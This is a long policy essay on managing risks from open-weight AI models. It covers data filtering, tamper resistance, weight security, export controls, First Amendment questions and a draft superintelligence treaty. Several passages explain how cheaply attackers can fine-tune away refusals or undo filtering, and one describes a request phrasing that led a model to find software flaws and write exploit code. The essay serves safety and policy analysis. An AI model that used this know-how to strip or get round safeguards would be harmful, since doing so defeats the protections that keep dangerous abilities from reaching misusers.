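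### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

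This matters because AI models increasingly search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper gains less from a model that reads it to them. That is true of a single fact, but much less so of a long project, where the hard part is knowing which papers to look for and how to combine them. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and models trained on a field may likewise search it better than models that were not. If so, filtering would still have some value even when the model can search. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

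Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. It can keep a model from learning specialised facts that appear in few documents, but in studies, removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, because a model needs no rare knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request. Computer security poses a different problem. Attacking a network takes largely the same skills as defending it, so a filter that removed knowledge of attacks would also remove much of the knowledge needed for defence.

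The amount of filtering also seems to matter. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the share of several other biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the cuts had no visible effect. Halving the number of documents on a topic may still leave enough for a model to learn it.

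### Testing the worst case before release

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company cannot withdraw copies that people already have of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which were being downloaded more than 3 million times a month by early 2026. A developer therefore needs to find out what others could do with an open-weight model before publishing it.

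The usual safety test checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which gives little information about what it could do once someone has removed the refusals. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At $4 per H100-hour, $1 million buys about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 per cent of gpt-oss's training compute. That budget is about 20,000 times the $50 spent on the fine-tuning run against the filtered models.

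For biology, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it to search the web and answer specialised questions. For computer security, it trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company then asked whether the modified model reached OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

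For the first question, the team compared gpt-oss with o3, a private OpenAI model that the company had already judged below the High level. The modified gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the rest. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two did about equally well on average. In computer security, gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, and neither could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. An internal safety group at OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field.

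For the second question, OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was usually the best at biology, but by small margins. On the SecureBio tests, it beat the DeepSeek model by 3 to 5 points when both could search the web. OpenAI decided that the added risk was small and published the weights.

The rival models had not received the same dangerous training, so their maximum capabilities were probably higher than their scores suggested. The comparison therefore probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens OpenAI's answer to the second question. The answer to the first is less secure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were fairly simple, and that they did not try restoring the biological documents the company had filtered out. Methods also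 improve after release while the published weights stay the same, so an attacker in 2028 will be able to use that year's techniques on gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues recognise another risk in comparing each new model only with its rivals. If every developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks harmless on its own, but the combined increase in danger does not. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level.

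Few developers have followed this example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models describe no tampering tests. Some companies may run such tests privately, but outsiders cannot rely on results they have not seen.

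The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates data filtering and audits with full access to the weights among the most important precautions. It notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering, but that their current methods and the effectiveness of those methods are not public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards on open-weight models as a major gap in the evidence.

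### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved research problems in five groups, ordered from a model's training data to its use by other people.

| Group | Number | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter huge collections in many languages and media; how abilities emerge from data, including harmless data |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | How to make unlearning last; how to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it using harmful information it looks up |
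| Testing under tampering | 4 | How to build reliable benchmarks; which modifications a worst-case test should include; how to find the strongest attacks and defences efficiently; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Whether users could reconstruct parts of a model that the developer holds back; how to make such partial releases fast enough; whether locked hardware or encryption is practical |
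| Tracing models after release | 3 | Marking weights with a hidden signature; working out which model someone adapted; proving how someone trained a model |

The first two groups of problems concern how hard it is to remove a safeguard, and the third concerns whether anyone can measure that difficulty reliably. The third may be more urgent, because a developer with an untested safeguard may publish a model that it would otherwise have kept private.

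Releasing a model in stages would give developers a chance to change their minds. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, so that users would need the server to run the model. But attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and constantly exchanging data with the server slows the model down. Encrypting the weights so that users could run the model without reading them would be safer, but current techniques only work for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Casper and colleagues consider all these arrangements steps toward an open release, because a model that depends on its developer's server is not yet open-weight.

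Tracing could show where a harmful model came from, but would not prevent misuse. A platform such as Hugging Face could use tracing to find altered copies of a model it had already removed.

### Whether tamper resistance can keep up

Open-weight models are close behind private ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at about a year, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months. Safeguards therefore have to improve quickly if developers are to rely on them when open-weight models reach the abilities that worry companies today.

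Some results suggest that filtering will be harder to undo in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing it took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 650 million parameters and between 14 and 24 × 10^18 for one with 3 billion. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filtering in a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That is a long way to extrapolate from protein models. Another important uncertainty is that Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in language models.

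The falling cost of training limits how much protection a safeguard can provide. Training a model like those in the Deep Ignorance study from scratch takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or $63,000 at $4 per H100-hour. Even a perfect safeguard could not make an attacker spend more than that, because the attacker could train a new model instead. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, this ceiling will fall to about $2,300 in three years, even without cheaper chips. For gpt-oss, the ceiling is about $14 million now and would be $500,000 in three years. Safeguards on large models could therefore be much more expensive to remove, but present methods fall far short of the ceiling. Reversing the Deep Ignorance filter costs $100, less than 0.2 per cent of the ceiling for that model.

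Skill is becoming a weaker barrier too, because AI systems can now do much of the programming that fine-tuning requires. Data is the remaining barrier, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous biological data as well as filtering it. Their results give this some support. When they withheld only some families of viruses, the models stayed poor mainly at those families and did not work out the missing knowledge from the others. But restricting data would do little about knowledge already in thousands of published papers.

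Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether tamper resistance can become a meaningful barrier. On the present evidence, filtering is worth doing because it requires little of developers and stops people who would not bother to fine-tune a model. But filtering is a poor reason to publish a model that a worst-case test has found dangerous. The only dependable safeguard for such a model is to keep its weights private, by choice or because the law requires it.

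### The precedent of denatured fuel

None of these studies compares model safeguards with nuclear fuel, but the nuclear industry once had a similar hope of making its fuel safe to distribute. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed leaving some reactors in national hands and "denaturing" their fuel. This meant mixing the explosive form of uranium or plutonium with another form of the same element, making it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate two forms of one element, so a government would need a large and conspicuous plant to reverse the process. The report warned that later discoveries might make denatured material usable in weapons.

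Denaturing worked fairly well for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot be used directly in a bomb, because nearly all of it is uranium-238. A state can enrich the fuel further, and if the fuel is already 4 per cent uranium-235, about three-quarters of the enrichment work is done. But the state still needs centrifuges and, by the IAEA's estimate, months rather than days.

The idea of using plutonium-240 to make plutonium unsuitable for weapons failed. This isotope gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, but in 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade. The IAEA now applies the same significant quantity to almost all plutonium, whatever its mix of isotopes.

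Unlearning has turned out to be rather like denaturing plutonium, because the dangerous ingredient is still there and a skilled person can work around the treatment. A model trained on filtered data is closer to low-enriched uranium, since someone has to supply what is missing. But reversing the filtering takes only a few rented chips for about a day, which no inspector would notice. Nobody tracks downloaded copies the way the IAEA tracks reactor fuel.

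Copying makes the difference larger still. A state that enriches enough uranium for one bomb has to repeat the work for the next, while a person who restores a model's missing knowledge can publish the new weights for everyone. Undoing a model safeguard therefore has to take more resources than even the most determined person willing to share the result would spend. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without refusals, which shows that many people are willing to share.

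## Restricting the release and export of model weights

A developer that cannot make a dangerous model safe to publish can keep the weights on its own servers, and a government can require it to. Governments can also control which foreign companies receive weights privately. Both kinds of rule have to work before the weights are published, because nobody can reverse publication.

### Why publication is final

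If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, inspectors can notice that it is missing, and police can recover it. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had left at a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee, so it could no longer be stolen from Kazakhstan.

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory of a company's servers would not reveal the theft. The company has to catch the copying while it happens. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 54 minutes. Anyone who has the file can pass it on. A court can order a website to delete its copy, but nobody has a list of the other copies.

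The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set a policy of refusing most licences to send the most advanced model weights abroad. BIS did so partly because it expected that even one diversion would be hard to contain and could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model could do.

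### Weights and weapon designs

Weights are information, so in some ways they resemble a bomb design more than plutonium. American law has controlled such designs since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law covers it as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document.

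The government tested the born-secret doctrine in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge blocked it, reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

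The judge's argument about irreversible mistakes applies equally to model weights, but published weights are easier to use than a published bomb design. Morland's readers still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so nuclear safeguards kept working after the secret was out. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1 405B can run the finished model with only eight H100s, which cost about $32 an hour to rent.

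The other difference is that Congress could define the subject of bomb design fairly narrowly. Nearly everything a large AI model can do is harmless, but its dangerous abilities are in the same file as the rest, so a born-secret rule for all weights above a compute threshold would cover ordinary chatbots.

### Protecting weights before release

A rule about who may receive model weights achieves little if a rival can steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels, each based on the attackers a company should be able to stop.

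| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $280 million at $4 per H100-hour. A government that could steal the resulting weights for $10 million would save about $270 million, so a company that protects its best weights only to security level 3 is an attractive target. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach level 5.

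One useful defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to remove a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. These limits are harder to apply when a company runs its model in many data centres, because each one needs a copy of the weights.

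Nuclear plants also match their security to the value of the material they hold. International guidelines call for the strictest protection for 2 kg or more of plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity. Each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, which the IAEA advises on but does not police. AI companies have mostly set their own security standards.

Once a company publishes a model, security can protect only its unreleased models.

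### Controls at release and afterwards

A government's next chance to intervene is before release, when it could require a test or licence. It could require a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss and forbid publication if the model failed. After publication, officials could fine the developer, and defenders could use the test results to decide what to prepare for, but neither would remove copies people had already downloaded.

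Developers can also release a model in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It published progressively larger versions and released the full one that November. By August, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. As with Morland's article, the delay lasted about six months before publication by someone else made it pointless.

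Sharing weights with a selected group is riskier still. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Staged access works better when the developer keeps the weights and lets selected customers use the model over the internet, because the developer can then close an account or change the rules.

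Websites that host models can remove a file, which makes it harder for casual users to find. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies stayed available elsewhere. A hosting site could do more by not publishing each new model until someone has tested it, but developers could use another site.

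Cloud companies keep the most influence after a model's weights are published, because few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory. That takes at least 13 H100 chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. The 16 chips would cost $480,000 to buy or $64 an hour to rent. A cloud company that offers such a model as a service can filter its answers, and one that rents out the chips can check its customers' identities.

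A customer who rents a private machine can still load any weights. The cloud company could scan for the hashes of forbidden files, but even slight fine-tuning changes a model's hash. Users can also compress the weights to half a byte each, which halves the memory they need, and smaller models run on a good desktop computer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. On this evidence, cloud services are the best remaining chokepoint, but mainly for the largest models.

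### The American rule of January 2025

The United States first tried to control weights directly in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Under the new rule, companies needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever the destination. Officials would refuse applications by default. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, did not need a licence for most destinations if they met security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced with chips based on American technology.

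The rule did not restrict remote use. A company could keep its weights on a secure server and sell the model's outputs to customers abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presented this as a way for other countries to benefit from the best models.

It also exempted every model with published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP and judged that, for now, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks. The exemption followed the bureau's general practice. It meant that an American company could publish a powerful model's weights to the whole world without a licence, but would need a licence to send the same weights to one Brazilian firm, and would probably not get it.

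The government never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the rule was still legally in force. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

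### The June 2026 directive

The United States applied its strictest control on any AI model to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, neither of which could be downloaded. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, and they used the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong protections against misuse in hacking. Mythos had fewer protections and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

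Amazon researchers then found a way to phrase requests so that Fable pointed out flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

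On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Within three weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn the model, changed its protections and restored it. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done any of this to copies that people had already downloaded.

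Anthropic also tested whether the technique had revealed anything unusual. Several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the directive cut off hundreds of millions of potential users from an ability that anyone could already get by downloading an open-weight model.

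The legal basis was also new, because the directive treated remote use as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American export law had long treated offering software for download abroad as an export, but had not treated letting foreigners use it on an American server as one. The directive relied partly on a power to block sales that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners from every country.

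Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this worldwide reach unprecedented. The law firm also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked that authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

### Exemptions for open-weight models

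Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. Anthropic has since promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their protections. In August 2026 the administration reportedly exempted open-weight models from this review. If so, the review covered only models that companies could still withdraw after release.

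China is moving towards a somewhat different system. On 16 October 2026 it published 40 draft additions to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of these, 23 concern AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

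AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Six days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

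The exemption for published technology is sensible, since a licence requirement cannot make it secret again. The final list's treatment of new releases matters more. If it requires even a simple licence for them, Chinese officials will be able to stop a restricted model before its weights are public, a standing power that American officials lack. However, China's stated concern is national security and the loss of core technology, so its officials might approve a model that was dangerous to other countries but contained nothing they wanted to protect.

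### How much time a restriction buys

Withholding one set of weights does not stop other developers from publishing a model that is just as capable. The useful measure is therefore a delay:

time gained = date when someone else publishes an equally capable model − date when this developer would have published

For a leading closed model, this is roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had put the lag at a year. Estimates for cybersecurity range from four to seven months, with Epoch AI's October figure at the upper end.

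Restrictions on open-weight developers can also gain time. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, the open frontier would therefore fall back about three months. Stopping only Moonshot would probably gain less time, because other Chinese companies would continue publishing theirs.

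If the leading developers in the United States and China kept their weights private, the next developer to publish weights would probably have much less computing power. A group with a tenth of the compute might need seven months to two years to catch up, depending on how fast algorithms improve. The two countries could therefore gain more time by cooperating than either could alone, though nobody can confidently say how much.

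The measured lag of three months could be too short or too long. Developers may train open-weight models to do well on benchmarks, in which case the real gap is wider. Some also train on the answers of closed models, so limiting access to closed models might slow them down. And companies finish models before they release them, so an ability first appears more than three months before its first open release.

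Whether a lag of a few months is useful depends on the danger. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so three months allows time for about one round of repairs. This is the reason for giving Mythos to defenders first. Vaccines take longer. In 2020, about eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. Even a seven-month lag would be too short for that, although governments could use it to stockpile masks or tighten controls on companies that make DNA to order.

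An essay in Just Security, an American online journal on national security law, similarly concludes that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once people everywhere are adapting open-weight models.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a law against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication in advance, as it tried to do with *The Progressive*. If weights are not speech, the government has much more freedom to restrict them.

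The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the State Department for using export controls to stop him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was protected speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion, and the government let Bernstein publish before the full court could rule. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

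Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. Weights are used mainly to make a computer do something. Every object conveys information about itself, so conveying information about the model is not enough to make weights speech. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though taking it apart may be the best way to learn how it works.

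Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. People may have a right to use AI models, and a ban on sharing weights could interfere with it, although most users do not need the weights. Someone might also publish weights to protest AI regulation. Even then, the government could restrict the weights if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and went no further than necessary.

Lawfare, which published Rozenshtein's article, has also published the opposite argument, that language models have a strong claim to be speech because they are made from human expression and exist to produce more of it. A court that agreed would require any restriction to have a compelling reason and to be narrowly designed to serve it.

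The argument from what models are made of seems weaker than Rozenshtein's argument from what people do with them. But the government might win even if weights were speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the same reasoning to laws that restrict weights because of their dangerous abilities. No court has yet settled the question for weights.

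*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Court required censors to quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that it should be banned.

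Quick decisions would make a licensing system more useful as well as fairer. If an equally capable model will appear in three months anyway, a regulator that takes three months to refuse a licence prevents nothing by refusing. A court case as long as the one over *The Progressive* would take about six months, twice the delay in dispute.

### Openness and its limits

The June directive provided the best argument for open weights in 2026. Customers around the world lost access to Fable because one government sent a letter to one company, while anyone running a downloaded model was unaffected. A hospital or ministry outside the United States has good reason to want a model that no foreign government can switch off, even if it is a few months behind the best.

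Open weights also help researchers and smaller companies. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited independent AI safety groups and small firms that make translation software as examples. Much of the research on tamper resistance would be impossible without downloadable models. Open weights increase competition too, since many developers have turned to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

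According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering limiting that competition through trade restrictions on Moonshot AI and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many signatories benefit from open models, while companies that sell access to closed models would benefit from the restrictions, so neither group is neutral.

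Just Security has also published the practical objection that export controls would force developers to check everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. This is a strong objection to using export law to restrict model weights. A domestic rule against publishing a particular dangerous model would address misuse inside the United States, but it would end open access to that model.

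The case for limits is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall one it has released. As an invented example, suppose open release would be worth $100 million a month to the public, but the model might help someone cause a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. A three-month delay would cost $300 million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that pandemic by more than 0.03 percentage points. Because a pandemic is so costly, the decision can depend on a probability too small for anyone to measure, so people who agree on the benefits of openness can still disagree completely about a release.

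The short lag between closed and open models weakens the arguments both for and against withholding any single model. If someone else will publish an equally capable one in three months, withholding this one delays the misuse and the benefits by only three months. A rule that covers every developer matters much more, because it could delay both for years.

A reasonable national policy would leave most open-weight models unrestricted and temporarily withhold those that fail a worst-case test, with a quick decision and a right of appeal. If the risk is hacking, a delay of a few months would let defenders use the model first to find and fix vulnerabilities. If the risk is biological, defences can take a year or more, and one country's restriction would probably not last long enough unless other countries with leading developers adopted it too.

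## Draft agreements modelled on nuclear treaties

Countries that jointly restrict AI need rules on membership, who verifies compliance and how to respond to violations. Three proposals combine the separate controls into agreements with such rules, and all three borrow from nuclear treaties.

The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example of what a ban on superintelligence could look like. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for such a ban until the public supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The draft has 15 articles in treaty language, with precedents for each. Scher and colleagues call many of its numbers guesses, and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

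### Who joins and who decides

Any state could join the MIRI agreement. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so any unauthorised training above the agreed limits would count as an attempt to develop superintelligence.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. The two countries would pay for it and make decisions by consensus. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and classify research. Its director-general could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

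Scher and colleagues modelled the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can decide by majority vote. The Council would have two members, which makes it closer to the American-Soviet arms treaties, under which each side did its own checking. Under the draft, both governments would also run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

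Unlike the NPT, the MIRI agreement would apply its training limits equally to all countries, including the United States and China, although only those two would control the rules.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. There is a nuclear precedent. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

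### What members could train

The draft's two main compute thresholds, for monitoring and for prohibition, are far below the compute used in frontier training runs. For a run between the two thresholds, the developer would have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and give written permission. Either side could refuse. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training, and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

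These rules would affect ordinary projects. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 5 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a Brazilian bank doing this would need an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, including some above the prohibition threshold. It would probably need to make many, or inspectors would spend most of their time inspecting harmless work.

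The draft cites two precedents for numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that the United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Unlike a compute threshold, both treaties directly limited the source of danger, whether explosions or ships.

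### Gathering the chips

Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and make sure it was at a declared site. It would also have to give the technical body a register of the chips and their serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

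Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold but two years to reach the prohibition threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Clusters of that size are very hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home. The smallest data centres that satellites can reliably detect hold about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They propose relying on sales records, domestic police and informants. An honest government could enforce the rule that way, but a rival government would have trouble confirming that the rule had been enforced.

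Two hundred clusters of 16 chips each would hold 3,200 chips, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 90 days if distributed training lost no efficiency. The draft forbids linking these clusters, but inspectors would not know where they were.

The register follows the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of their missile sites. The precedent for monitoring chip factories is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which for 13 years let inspectors stand at the gates of certain missile plants, weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. Chips are harder to monitor because inspectors cannot tell what a chip does by looking at it, so they would have to follow production from the start.

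Inspectors would continuously check how owners used their chips at declared sites. If the technical body decided that no available method could rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. One way to avoid a shutdown would be to connect the chips with cables too slow for ordinary training. Distributed training weakens that method, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

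### Limits on research

The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training that could escape monitoring, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as controlled or banned, and would monitor the controlled research. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

Scher and colleagues say they are not enthusiastic about this but consider it unavoidable, because as algorithms improve, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

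To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work is a precedent for keeping such people employed.

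That may work for large teams, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. Nuclear safeguards offer little help, because the Additional Protocol requires states to report some research on the fuel cycle but does not ban research into better reactors.

### Inspections, force and withdrawal

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, during which other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

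The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas the draft would require every member of the Executive Council to agree. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory and block a finding that they had broken the agreement. This is a serious flaw in a treaty designed mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. Excluding the accused state from the vote would fix it but might make both governments less willing to sign.

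Penalties would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The member would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the attack afterwards. Precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, which never consented to such attacks, members of this agreement would promise in advance not to retaliate against a justified one.

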